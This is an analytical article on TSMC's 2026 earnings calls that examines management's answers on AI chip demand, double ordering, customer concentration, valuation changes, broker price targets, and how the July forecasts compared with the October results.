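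At the end of July, Microsoft and Amazon both confirmed that they would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the following year, 金融界 reported. By 7 August, the consensus forecast for cloud companies' 2026 spending was about $800 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

These plans greatly weakened the fear of an early cut. They also counted against the efficiency argument, since companies were still increasing their budgets after seeing the cheaper Chinese models. But the BIS had warned that companies in a race would keep spending, so larger budgets are poor evidence that the spending will earn a good return. Growing sales to AI users are much more convincing evidence.

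The concern about funding grew. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in August that the five largest cloud companies together spent more in the second quarter than their operations brought in. They were still very profitable and could borrow, so their orders for the next year looked fairly safe. Investors had less evidence about demand in later years, when most of the factories TSMC was planning in July would open. Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer of the investment firm Valueworks, said a fairly strong rebound in chip stocks would not surprise him, but he doubted that they would lead the next stage of the bull market and thought their profit growth was unsustainable.

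## How TSMC's management answered questions about demand

Analysts raised many of these doubts with TSMC's management at the July conference. The table lists their questions about whether demand would last, taken from LSEG's transcript. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang answered the first, and C.C. Wei answered the rest.

| Question | Asked by | Answer | Number given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will TSMC spend on factories and equipment from 2026 to 2028? | Sunny Lin, UBS | "Even more significantly higher" than in the past three years | No |
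| Will TSMC raise its January forecast that AI chip sales would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year? | Charlie Chan, Morgan Stanley | Growth is stronger than that | No |
| Will chips still be short at the end of 2027? | Gokul Hariharan, JPMorgan | Demand will be very strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip | Dates only |
| Could chips end up waiting for unfinished data centers? | Gokul Hariharan, JPMorgan | TSMC is checking the data centers' progress | No |
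| Does TSMC rely too much on a few customers? | Jim Fontanelli, Arete | It isn't a concern, and many new companies are growing | No |
| Will TSMC finance its customers' customers? | Jim Fontanelli, Arete | Not so far | Not applicable |
| How fast will sales grow over the next couple of years? | Haas Liu, Bank of America | Business will be very good | No |
| Does demand for the newest chips exceed supply by more than 30% to 50%? | Robert Sanders, Deutsche Bank | The gap is "very big" | No |
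| Have TSMC's plans for expanding capacity changed? | Evelyn Yu, Goldman Sachs | The growth is now bigger | No |

Management gave analysts almost no figures for the years after 2026. Wei told Chan that the AI growth rate kept increasing, "so we don't know how to answer this question". That is a reasonable excuse for not giving an exact forecast, but TSMC could have given a minimum, as it did in April when it forecast 2026 growth of "above 30%". Without a number, investors will find it hard to say later that management was wrong.

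### What the answers imply in numbers

Huang's answer about capital spending was less bold than it sounded, because it would hold even if annual spending stopped growing after 2026. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of its April conference, the company spent $101 billion in the previous three years. If it spends $62 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its budget, and the same in 2027 and 2028, the total will be $186 billion, which is 84% more. Wei said spending would keep growing, so $186 billion is probably a minimum.

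In January Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs had suggested that TSMC would spend $200 billion from 2026 through 2028. Huang would not give a figure. TSMC would reach $200 billion by spending $69 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, only 11% more than in 2026.

TSMC gave the AI growth forecast at its January conference, recorded in *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It covers AI accelerators, which TSMC defines as graphics processors, custom AI chips and the controllers for high-bandwidth memory in data centers. Growth of 55% a year from 2024 to 2029 would multiply sales by about nine, and 58% by almost ten. The previous forecast, in the mid-40s according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, would have multiplied sales by a little over six. In April Wei said growth was heading toward the higher 50s, so "stronger" in July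 presumably means at least a tenfold increase.

That forecast leaves out central processors (CPUs). In April, Charles Shi of Needham asked whether TSMC would start to include them, and Wei said the company couldn't tell which CPUs were for AI servers and which were for ordinary ones. In July, Wei said AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, were reviving demand for CPUs, so the forecast excludes some of the growth that AI brings to TSMC.

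TSMC also forecast in January that its total revenue would grow by close to 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would take it from about $90 billion to roughly $275 billion. But TSMC now expects at least $171 billion in 2026, so it could reach $275 billion by growing only 17% a year after that. Chan asked about this forecast too, and Wei didn't update it. Growth may slow that much, but Wei's optimism about the next few years suggests that the January forecast was out of date.

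### How TSMC tests demand

Wei said TSMC assesses demand both from the top down and from the bottom up. A top-down forecast uses the size of the whole market to estimate how many chips it will need. A bottom-up forecast adds up what each customer plans to buy. If the customers' combined plans far exceed what the market can absorb, some customers are too optimistic.

The bottom-up forecast benefits from TSMC's knowledge of its customers' product plans, since customers have to start working with it at least two to three years before production. The top-down forecast is harder for outsiders to judge. In January Lu asked how much growth in tokens, and how many gigawatts of data centers, TSMC had assumed in its AI forecast. Wei said chips were improving so fast that he had "lost the track". TSMC's planners may have better figures, but investors have not seen them.

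TSMC also checks its customers' plans with the cloud companies that will buy the chips. Wei said in January that he had spent three or four months talking to customers and all the cloud providers. He said they showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one told him it had helped its social media service. He also looked at their finances and said the companies were "very rich". That was less reassuring by July, when Amazon had almost no free cash flow and Alphabet was about to report that its own had turned negative.

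As further evidence, Wei said that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own factories by 1% or 2%. At the second quarter's level of sales, an extra 1% of output would be worth about NT$13 billion a quarter if TSMC could sell all of it. This evidence is useful because TSMC can measure the gain directly, but it comes from one unusually sophisticated company.

Finally, TSMC checks the data centers themselves. Hariharan asked in July how the company avoided making chips that would sit unused until a building or its power supply was ready. Wei said TSMC was checking the buildings, their locations and the racks (the frames that hold the servers) to make sure its chips would not go into storage. He didn't say how many sites TSMC had checked or how many were late.

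Wei's answer in January had been more detailed but not entirely convincing. TSMC had looked at power supplies, turbines, racks and cooling systems, and he said "so far, so good". On electricity, he relied partly on a cloud company that told him it had planned its supply five or six years earlier. That would have been in 2020 or 2021, before the AI boom, when few companies could have foreseen how much power they would need. The cloud companies also told him to concentrate on the chip shortage, but buyers who want more chips have a reason to say that. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* that by June Wei himself was naming power among the bottlenecks.

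TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of how others use the final products (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). That passage was about export controls, after some of TSMC's AI chips had reached the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei through intermediaries. Cloud companies have no such reason to hide their data centers from TSMC, and a half-finished building is easy to see. TSMC would probably find it much harder to learn whether a finished building is using all the chips delivered to it.

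### Double ordering

Wei told Hariharan that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that a chief executive's job is to be aggressive, so TSMC has to use its own judgment. In effect, he admitted that customers were asking for more chips in total than they would buy.

One cause can be double ordering, when customers in a shortage order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. Suppose a foundry can make 100,000 wafers a month and divides them in proportion to orders. Three customers need a total of 120,000. They expect to get less than they order, so each orders 50% more than it needs.

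| Customer | Wafers needed | Wafers ordered | Wafers received | Orders once supply is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 60,000 | 33,000 | 40,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 30,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |

The customers gain nothing from this, because they would have received the same number of wafers if they had all ordered honestly. But if only C had ordered honestly, it would have received about 12,000 wafers instead of 17,000, so it has good reason to exaggerate too.

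The foundry receives orders for 80% more wafers than it can make, but its customers need only 20% more. If it expands to 150,000 wafers a month, customers no longer need to exaggerate, and their orders fall by a third. A fifth of the foundry's capacity then stands idle, even though customers need as many chips as before.

Orders can also exceed real demand when no customer exaggerates, which is closer to what Wei described. Suppose two chip designers are competing for a contract that will take 10,000 wafers. Each sincerely expects to win and asks TSMC for 10,000, so TSMC receives requests for 20,000 wafers when only 10,000 will be needed.

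TSMC can ask the cloud company awarding the contract and learn that the company needs only 10,000 wafers. But cloud companies also compete with each other. If two of them each plan a data center for the same AI developer, both will tell TSMC that they need chips. Asking more cloud companies won't correct this double counting, and the BIS's warning about companies racing for the same market suggests it could be large.

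If customers exaggerated their needs even moderately, the shortage would be much smaller than it appeared. Sanders said analysts assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometer and below was 30% to 50% greater than TSMC could supply. If customers had inflated their orders by 20%, demand would exceed supply by only 8% to 25%, and if they had inflated them by 50%, there would be no shortage. Wei called the gap "very big" but didn't say whether he meant before or after TSMC had discounted what customers told it.

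Double ordering was probably less of a problem for TSMC than elsewhere in the chip industry. A buyer of simple parts can place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one. That is difficult with leading-edge chips, because engineers design each chip for one foundry's process. Wei said that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk at 7-Eleven, where an unhappy customer can go to another store.

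TSMC may also disregard some of its customers' exaggerated demand when it allocates wafers. Wei said the company was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, graphics processors and other AI chips. If TSMC allocates wafers according to what a data center needs, a customer gains little by ordering too many of one kind of chip.

Paying deposits also makes customers less likely to exaggerate their demand. But at the end of June TSMC held only NT$234 billion in deposits, or about 17 days of sales. TSMC may have become stricter later in the year. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) described unconfirmed reports in November that customers had to pay cash for orders above a credit limit.

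TSMC's forecasts in 2026 were too low. In September, a TSMC executive said the company's forecast of equipment purchases for the year had almost doubled within six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). This suggests that its planners were not simply accepting the most optimistic figures they heard. It doesn't rule out double ordering, which would also have made orders exceed their forecasts.

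### Dependence on a few customers

Fontanelli said TSMC appeared to depend more on its five largest customers than at any time in its history. Wei replied that this was not a concern, because the AI industry had many new companies, some growing very fast.

TSMC is more cautious in its reports. In its 2024 annual report, it listed sales concentration as a risk and said its ten largest customers had provided 68% of revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024.

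The figures for the largest customers support Wei better. The biggest customer's share of revenue fell from 25% in 2023 to 22% in 2024 and 19% in 2025. The combined share of the two biggest changed little, from 34% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. The newsletter TechSoda identified Apple as the largest customer in 2024 and Nvidia as the second. The two swapped places in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*, which also cited a projection that they would together reach 40% of revenue.

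Wei's answer dealt with the risk of relying on too few customers, which is smaller than the risk that they all cut their orders at the same time. If Nvidia alone ordered 30% less, TSMC would lose about 6% of its revenue, based on Nvidia's share in 2025. If sales of all high-performance computing chips fell by 30%, TSMC would lose about 20%, based on their share in the second quarter. New AI chip designers make TSMC less dependent on Nvidia, but many of them sell to the same few cloud companies, so their orders could fall together.

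Fontanelli also asked whether TSMC would invest in the companies that use its customers' chips, as some of those customers were doing. Wei said TSMC had made no such arrangements so far. TSMC is therefore not funding its own sales, though some of those sales may depend on money from its customers' investments.

### What management said earlier in the year

Wei had answered similar questions in January and April, and at the annual shareholder meeting on 4 June.

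| | January | April | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth in 2026 | Close to 30% | Above 30% | Above 30% | Slightly above 40% |
| Yearly growth in AI accelerator sales, 2024–2029 | Mid to high 50s percent | Toward the higher 50s | No new forecast | Stronger, no figure |
| When supply might catch up | He hoped the gap would narrow in 2028–2029 | Supply would stay very tight | Not for "a long time" | No date |
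| How long strong demand will last | He didn't know, but expected many years | Several years | He didn't know when spending would level off | Until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip |

The forecasts for 2026 became more optimistic during the year, and sales justified this. First-quarter revenue grew about 41% in US dollars, and the guidance for the second quarter implied another 32%. Wei had told analysts in January that TSMC tended to be conservative. In June he repeated a forecast that was already old, as Cabili (2026) reported in *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*. He was probably keeping to a schedule, since in April he had promised Lin a more precise forecast in July.

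His language was much stronger than that forecast. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quoted him calling the year's growth "insane". The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices* reported him saying that customers were still upbeat and suppliers throughout the chip industry were struggling to keep up.

Wei was consistently less sure about how long the boom would last. When Hariharan asked him in January how long the cycle could go on, Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, though AI demand looked "endless" to him. Asked in June when TSMC's capital spending might level off, he answered "Honestly, I don't know" and added that he saw no sign that called for a slowdown, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026). That is only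 limited reassurance, because TSMC has to order its factories years ahead.

The claim that chips will stay in short supply through 2027 has better evidence, because it depends largely on construction schedules. Wei said in January that TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He said in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. Of the three new 3-nanometer factories, the one in Taiwan is due to start production in the first half of 2027, the one in Arizona in the second half, and the one in Japan in 2028. Unless demand weakens, they will come too late to end the shortage before 2028.

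The schedules are much less reassuring about 2028 and 2029. TSMC will have far more capacity by then, which is why Wei hoped in January that the gap would narrow. Yu noted that TSMC had already planned to expand 2-nanometer capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, almost tripling it, and Wei said the plan was now bigger. If the dip Wei couldn't rule out came in those years, it would come as the new factories opened.

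Some of the other answers had changed since April, when Lin asked whether TSMC might spend more to keep customers from going to competitors. Wei said then that TSMC built capacity to meet customers' demand, "not because of our competitor". When Hariharan asked almost the same question in July, Wei said that TSMC always considered the competition and "that's number one". He may only have meant that it was the first item on a list. But if TSMC builds partly to keep customers away from Samsung and Intel, its higher spending is weaker evidence of demand.

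Huang had also told Lin in April that revenue should grow faster than capital spending over the next several years, if TSMC did its job right. In 2026, spending will probably grow faster than revenue. Spending of $62 billion would be 52% more than in 2025, while TSMC expects revenue to grow slightly more than 40%. His forecast could still hold if revenue growth outpaces spending growth by enough in later years to make up for 2026.

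### Why management sounded so confident

Management had good evidence of demand for 2026. TSMC's factories were almost full, its sales were growing quickly and customers were paying in advance. For 2028 and later, management relied mainly on what customers and cloud companies said they would need. Those companies may believe their forecasts, but most can still change their plans.

Some of Wei's answers gave investors no independent evidence that demand would justify TSMC's spending, because they cited the spending itself. When Chan asked about AI growth, Wei pointed out that TSMC was raising its capital spending "with a good reason". When Liu asked about future sales, Wei said they would correspond to TSMC's investment, which was based on its forecast of demand.

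TSMC also had reasons to sound confident in public. It had just announced a larger budget and needed shareholders to accept it. It wanted equipment makers to deliver faster, which they are more likely to do if they expect the orders to continue. Customers who believe more capacity is coming have less reason to try Samsung or Intel. Lin told management it was essential to show determination to expand. In June Wei told shareholders to "please continue" if they wanted to buy more shares.

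But TSMC would lose a great deal by overestimating demand. If it builds too much capacity, it pays for the idle machines, while its customers benefit because they can get chips easily and perhaps more cheaply. Management therefore has a strong reason to question customers' forecasts in private, whatever it says to investors. Wei's remark about the truth is the best sign that it does. He also admitted that TSMC's judgment "might not be correct", which he had little reason to say if he only wanted to support the share price.

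### Weak demand for phones and computers

Management was less optimistic about consumer products. Wei said in January that higher memory prices would have no impact on TSMC in 2026 or 2027, because its customers sold mainly expensive phones and computers. In April he called the phone and computer market "a little bit softer", though expensive phones were still doing well. By July he was warning that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer products.

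TSMC's smartphone sales fell 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second. Part of the decline was seasonal, as sales had risen 11% in the last quarter of 2025. In July, Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked about the older processes that make simpler chips. Wei said the chips in short supply were mainly for AI data centers, such as those that manage power, and that demand for most other chips made with these processes was not especially strong.

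This warning is more believable than the promises about AI because management had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. It also makes the sales forecast more dependent on AI. High-performance computing was 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. For total revenue to rise 40% in 2026, high-performance computing has to grow about 58% if everything else grows 15%, or about 69% if everything else stays flat.

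## How analysts changed their forecasts and valuations

Most analysts accepted what TSMC's management told them in July. By 21 July they had raised their average forecast for third-quarter sales by 3.4% to $45.4 billion, and for 2026 sales by 4.1% to $171.6 billion, according to Qasim and Tyagi, who used S&P Global's Visible Alpha data. They also raised their forecasts for net income and earnings per share, partly because they expected higher margins. But they lowered their forecasts for free cash flow because TSMC would spend more on factories.

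The new sales forecasts are weak independent evidence of demand, because analysts mostly adopted TSMC's own numbers. Their third-quarter forecast was only $0.2 billion above the midpoint of TSMC's guidance. Their 2026 forecast implied growth of just over 40%, and TSMC had guided to slightly above 40%. The 2026 forecast rose by about $6.8 billion. The higher third-quarter forecast accounted for $1.5 billion of that, and better-than-expected second-quarter sales accounted for at most $1.2 billion. More than $4 billion of the increase was therefore in the fourth quarter, the furthest away.

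Analysts raised their forecasts for 3- and 5-nanometer chips but lowered them for 2 nanometer. They expected growth to come mainly from more wafers and fuller factories, and less from higher prices. *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, instead attributed the same TSMC guidance to AI demand and a faster-than-expected start to 2-nanometer production, and it predicted price increases in 2027. Both accounts can be right about 2 nanometer if the other analysts had expected an even faster start.

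### How a price falls while forecasts rise

The size of the fall in TSMC's earnings multiple depends on both the share price and the earnings forecast:

change in multiple = (1 + change in price) ÷ (1 + change in earnings forecast) − 1

TSMC's Taipei shares fell 7.3% on 17 July, from NT$2,470 to NT$2,290. Qasim and Tyagi don't say how much analysts revised their earnings forecasts, so the table uses three assumptions. Forecast earnings would rise 4.1% if they rose in line with forecast sales, and about 8% if analysts also added two percentage points to the year's operating margin.

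| Rise in earnings forecast | Change in multiple by 17 July | Change in multiple by 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.3% | −1.8% |
| 4.1% | −10.9% | −5.7% |
| 8% | −14.2% | −9.1% |

If investors had shared analysts' consensus forecast before the results, TSMC's valuation multiple most likely fell by 11% to 14% by 17 July. A multiple of 25, for example, would have dropped to about 22. The earnings revision should exclude the Vanguard gain because it won't recur.

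The memory maker Micron was a far more extreme case. By 17 July its shares had risen 197% in 2026, but its multiple of forecast earnings had fallen from 7.9 to 5.7, according to van Doorn. Analysts must therefore have roughly quadrupled their earnings forecasts. Van Doorn attributed such low multiples partly to investors' wariness of the industry's sharp cycles; Micron's sales had fallen 49% in its 2023 fiscal year.

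Many investors probably expected more from TSMC than the published consensus did, so the results were less of a positive surprise to them. Dolphin Research's *No 'blowout'; just 'ok.' Can TSM still carry the AI narrative?* (2026) estimated that professional investors, as opposed to brokers, had hoped for a third-quarter gross margin of about 67.5%, above TSMC's forecast of 65% to 67%. Dolphin also estimated that they expected a capital budget of about $58 billion. The midpoint of TSMC's new budget range was 7% above that figure, compared with 16% above the Visible Alpha consensus.

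Some brokers had been equally hopeful. The research firm Aletheia predicted a second-quarter gross margin of up to 69%, according to 三立新聞網's *毛利率挑戰69%！外資喊「它」目標價3500元 EPS上看108元* (2026), and TSMC achieved 67.7%. Jeff Pu of GF Securities expected third-quarter sales to grow 13% from the second quarter when the consensus was 9%, Webull reported. TSMC's guidance of about 12% was well above the consensus but slightly below Pu's forecast. The row for a 0% revision may best describe investors with similar expectations, because the results gave them no reason to raise their forecasts. But the share price still fell 7.3%, so even they must have become willing to pay less for the same earnings.

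### What a lower multiple can mean

A simple model with two outcomes shows how investors could become more pessimistic without expecting lower profits this year. Suppose a share is worth 120 if the AI boom lasts and 60 if it ends. If p is the chance that it lasts, then

price = 120p + 60(1 − p)

The chance that the boom lasts, p, is two-thirds at a price of 100 and one-half at a price of 90. For the price to fall 10%, p therefore has to fall by about 17 percentage points.

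Analysts usually forecast the outcome they think most likely, while the share price reflects both the chance that the AI boom lasts and the chance that it ends. Suppose good results raise the value of the share in a lasting boom from 120 to 125, and the share would be worth about 60 if the boom ended. The price can still fall to 90 if investors come to think the boom has only a 46% chance of lasting. Forecasts for 2026 may not change, since a boom that ends in 2028 would do little harm to sales in 2026.

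If TSMC's share price started at 100, its fall on 17 July would take it to 92.7 and lower the implied chance of a lasting boom from 67% to 55%. By 31 July the chance would be back at 64%. Investors learned some useful things in those two weeks, notably from Microsoft and Amazon, but forced selling is a more plausible cause of part of the swing than investors sharply changing their minds about the future of AI twice. The percentages also depend on the invented values. If the share were worth 130 in a lasting boom and 40 otherwise, a fall from 100 to 90 would lower the chance from 67% to only 56%.

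A higher required return could produce the same fall with no change in the odds. The required return is the yearly gain investors demand for holding a share, and it rises when interest rates rise or when investors become more nervous about risk. If a company's cash payments to shareholders grow steadily forever, then

price = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With cash of 4, a required return of 9.5% and growth of 5.5%, the share is worth 100. If the required return rises to 9.94%, it is worth 90. That rise, less than half a percentage point, is too small for anyone to observe directly. Interest rates were probably only a secondary cause in July, but investors could have demanded a higher return from chip stocks in particular after several weeks of unusually large price swings. No one can tell from a share price alone whether it fell for that reason or because of a new fear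 that the boom will end.

### Whether TSMC had become cheap

Dolphin calculated that TSMC's market value of $2.17 trillion was about 18 times its likely 2027 earnings, below what it considered the usual range of 20 to 30. Two articles by the market data company Barchart used earnings forecasts for a nearer period and gave higher multiples. *A $100 Billion Reason to Buy Taiwan Semi Stock Now*, published on Webull, gives 27.2, which is above the five-year average. *Taiwan Semiconductor Just Doubled Down on the AI Megatrend* gives 25.1 despite a higher share price, so it must use a higher earnings forecast.

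Dolphin's multiple of 18 depends on its assumption that sales would grow about 38% a year in 2026 and 2027. TSMC had come close to promising that growth for 2026. If sales grew 20% in 2027 instead of about 36%, and margins stayed the same, the multiple would be about 20, back within the usual range.

Margins are another risk, and the main concern of Charles Lemonides of Valueworks. He told 金融界 that chip companies' margins were far above their historical norm, so it was reasonable to expect a decline and only its timing was in doubt. He was talking about the whole industry, but his argument partly applies to TSMC, whose operating margin rose from about 49.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.3% a year later. If the margin fell back to 49.6% on the same sales, operating profit would be 18% lower and Dolphin's multiple would rise from 18 to about 22.

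TSMC is in a stronger position than most companies Lemonides had in mind because it has no close rival in leading-edge chips. Memory makers sell fairly similar products, and the prices of those products collapse when supply catches up. TSMC would still be extremely profitable if its margin returned to the 2025 level, but the shares were less of a bargain than a multiple of 18 makes them look.

### Views on chip stocks

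Vivek Arya, a chip analyst at Bank of America, made the best-known case for a recovery on 6 July, ten days before TSMC's results. The Philadelphia index had fallen 11% since the end of June after rising 88% in the second quarter. Arya called the fall a "summer reset" and predicted a rebound in the autumn, according to Wallstreetcn's *美银：芯片股“夏季回调、秋季反弹”* (2026).

Arya pointed out that the third quarter is usually the weakest for chip stocks. He also thought cloud companies would be slow to cut spending because they cared more about growing and keeping their equipment busy than about depreciation. He argued that cheap Chinese models would hurt the margins of AI software companies but increase AI use, and therefore chip orders.

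The seasonal pattern is the weakest of these arguments, since it doesn't explain why prices should recover in 2026 in particular. His point about cloud companies held up better, because they confirmed their budgets at the end of July. The timing was poor for anyone who bought immediately, since the index fell 21% in July and Micron, his favorite chip stock, fell 29%.

Morningstar's Brian Colello also expected heavy spending on AI processors to continue. In the firm's *Markets Brief*, he described chip stocks' multiples as reasonable and the shares as "shockingly volatile". Morningstar estimated that the typical chip stock was 18% undervalued at the end of March, 25% overvalued on 23 June and fairly valued on 6 July. Chip stocks then fell by about another tenth by the end of July.

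The economist Ed Yardeni became more cautious as prices fell. Around the start of July, Yardeni QuickTakes' *us market call a bubble in bubbles* suggested that semiconductors might be starting "a short pullback". Yardeni later thought a further 12% fall was possible. His view may still be right, but it changed after prices did, so it is hard to treat as separate evidence about where they will go next.

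Stephen Evans, chief investment officer of Pave Finance, was more hopeful than Lemonides, who doubted that chip stocks would lead the market again. Evans thought the chip cycle was not over and that investors could keep their shares if they could tolerate the price swings. A rebound lasting several months would fit both views, but the two men disagreed about how long chip companies could keep earning so much.

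### Brokers' price targets for TSMC

A price target is the price a broker expects a share to reach, usually within 12 months. *台積電獲9外資齊喊買 短期股價修正成逢低佈局機會* (高, 2026) reports that nine foreign brokers had targets of NT$3,000 or more by the morning of 17 July. An American broker it quotes said investors had simply hoped for too high a margin. TSMC had warned repeatedly about the costs of 2-nanometer production and overseas factories, so the broker saw the fall as a chance to buy. The shares had fallen as low as NT$2,375 by then, and two weeks later they were higher.

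The table takes Morgan Stanley's old and new targets from 东方财富网's *大摩：上调台积电目标价至2988新台币 维持“增持”评级* (2026), TD Cowen's from 东方财富网's *TD Cowen将台积电目标股价从400美元上调至440美元* (2026), and an unnamed broker's from 三立新聞網's *營收成長率至40%！「這龍頭」單季狂賺逾7千億 目標價上看3115元*. Goldman Sachs' new target comes from 中金在线's *大行评级｜高盛：上调台积电目标价至3100元新台币，AI需求增加带动全年指引乐观* (2026), and Barclays' new target comes from Barchart. The last column compares each new target with the Taipei close on 17 July or, for targets in US dollars, with the ADR price of about $426 implied by Barchart's article.

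| Broker | Before the call | After the call | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | NT$2,888 | NT$2,988 | 30% |
| Goldman Sachs | — | NT$3,100 | 35% |
| Unnamed broker | NT$2,885 | NT$3,115 | 36% |
| Barclays | — | $650 | 53% |
| TD Cowen | $400 | $440 | 3% |

Morgan Stanley raised its target by only 3.5%, but the share price gain implied by that target grew from 17% on 16 July to 30% a day later, mostly because the shares fell. The bank argued that TSMC's reliable profits would keep attracting money in a nervous market. Goldman Sachs had already expected TSMC's sales to grow 39% in 2026, so the company's new forecast was only slightly higher than Goldman's.

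TD Cowen was the most cautious of these brokers about TSMC. It raised its target by 10% but kept its "Hold" rating, which advises investors neither to buy more nor to sell. The new target implied almost no gain in the share price. Barchart suggested that TD Cowen was cautious because of TSMC's valuation and spending, though it did not quote the broker on either.

In July, Morningstar raised its fair value estimate, which is what it thinks a share is worth today, to $534 per ADR from the $428 it gave in *TSMC earnings* in April. It also raised its forecasts of TSMC's capital spending for 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22%, because it expected cloud companies to buy enough chips to justify the new factories. Part of that forecast depends on the machine maker ASML, which planned to increase its capacity by 30% in both 2027 and 2028.

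Morningstar suspected that TSMC had left the timing of its Arizona plan vague so that it could slow down if AI construction paused. Morningstar's company profile, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd 2330*, warns that foundries tend to add too much capacity when demand is strong and are then left with idle factories in a downturn.

### How far to trust the targets

Price targets are usually too high. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, compared American targets from 2000 to 2009 with the shares' returns over the following 12 months. On average, the targets implied returns 15 percentage points higher than the actual ones, and only 38% of the shares were at or above their targets after 12 months. Subtracting 15 points would reduce Morgan Stanley's implied gain to about 15% and turn TD Cowen's into a loss.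 This correction is rough because that decade included two severe market crashes.

One reason for the optimism is that many brokers belong to banks that want companies' business. *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that analysts whose banks had helped a company sell shares gave more favorable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than other analysts did, but their forecasts of the next year or two of earnings were not generally higher. That is a good reason to trust brokers more on TSMC's profits in 2026 than on its growth later in the decade. Their forecasts of its second-quarter sales and profit had been too low.

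The average target also depends on which brokers are included. Barchart's 17 analysts had an average target of $494.31, 16% above the share price. In September, 東森美洲電視's *AI需求炸裂！台積電大利多 外資目標價曝光* reported an average of $547.38, 28% above an ADR price of $428.91, which had barely changed. Some brokers had probably raised their targets, but the two averages may also cover different brokers.

By early October, 16 foreign brokers had targets from NT$2,700 to NT$4,200, with an average of NT$3,319, according to 三立新聞網's *台積出海投5千億鎂？*. On 15 October the shares traded at NT$2,440, slightly below their price just before the July results (黃, 2026, *台積電法說今揭曉！外資圈最高喊4,410元 6大關鍵決定後市風向*). All 16 targets were therefore above the market price. The July targets still had nine months to run, so it was too early to call them wrong, but because none of the brokers expected a fall, their targets gave investors little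 help in judging the risk of one.

That month, an American broker forecast that TSMC would earn NT$152.7 per share in 2027 and NT$189.9 in 2028, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積電法說前再獲外資看好！EPS上修、目標價調高*. The broker set a target price of about NT$3,050, or 20 times the 2027 forecast. This was 25% above the market price of NT$2,440, which was only 16 times the same forecast. The shares could reach the target if investors again became willing to pay 20 times earnings. They could also reach it at 16 times earnings, but only if, a year later, investors believed the forecast for 2028, when many of TSMC's new factories would be opening.

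## How the July forecasts compared with later results

TSMC sold more from July to September than it had forecast in July. On 15 October it raised its forecast for 2026 again, but its shares in New York fell that day.

### Monthly sales from July to September

The July and August figures below come from the monthly reports that TSMC (2026) published on 10 August and 10 September. The September figure is the quarter's total minus July and August.

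| Month | Sales | Change from the month before | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | NT$467.58 billion | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | NT$514.81 billion | +10.1% | +53.3% |
| September | About NT$512 billion | −0.6% | About +55% |

By 10 September, TSMC needed about NT$483 billion in September revenue to reach the top of its third-quarter forecast range, less than its August revenue. Investors again knew the quarter's revenue before results day. Multiplayer.it's *TSMC verso nuovi record, ma l'FMI avverte* ("TSMC heads for new records, but the IMF warns") reported on 12 October that quarterly revenue had risen 50% to a record.

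Currency movements inflated the monthly growth rates. A US dollar bought about 7% more New Taiwan dollars than a year earlier, so third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars. The US dollar rate was still higher than the second quarter's 33.7%.

### July's forecasts beside October's results

The July forecasts in the table come from TSMC's conference that month. The October figures come from Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of the next conference and from 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026).

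| | July forecast | October |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.72 billion |
| Third-quarter gross margin | 65–67% | 66.4% |
| Third-quarter operating margin | 56–58% | 58.7% |
| 2-nanometer share of wafer revenue | No figure (3% in the second quarter) | 8% |
| Capital spending in 2026 | $60–64 billion | Unchanged, with $13.8 billion spent in the third quarter |
| Revenue growth in 2026, US dollars | Slightly above 40% | About 44% |

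Analysts raised their forecasts after the July results, but third-quarter revenue was still 2.9% above the $45.4 billion they then expected. TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. The midpoint was 6% above analysts' consensus and 58% above revenue in the same quarter of 2025. If TSMC reaches that midpoint, its 2026 revenue will be about $176 billion.

TSMC's third-quarter gross margin was 66.4%, slightly above the middle of its own forecast range but below the roughly 67.5% that Dolphin Research estimated investors had hoped for in July.

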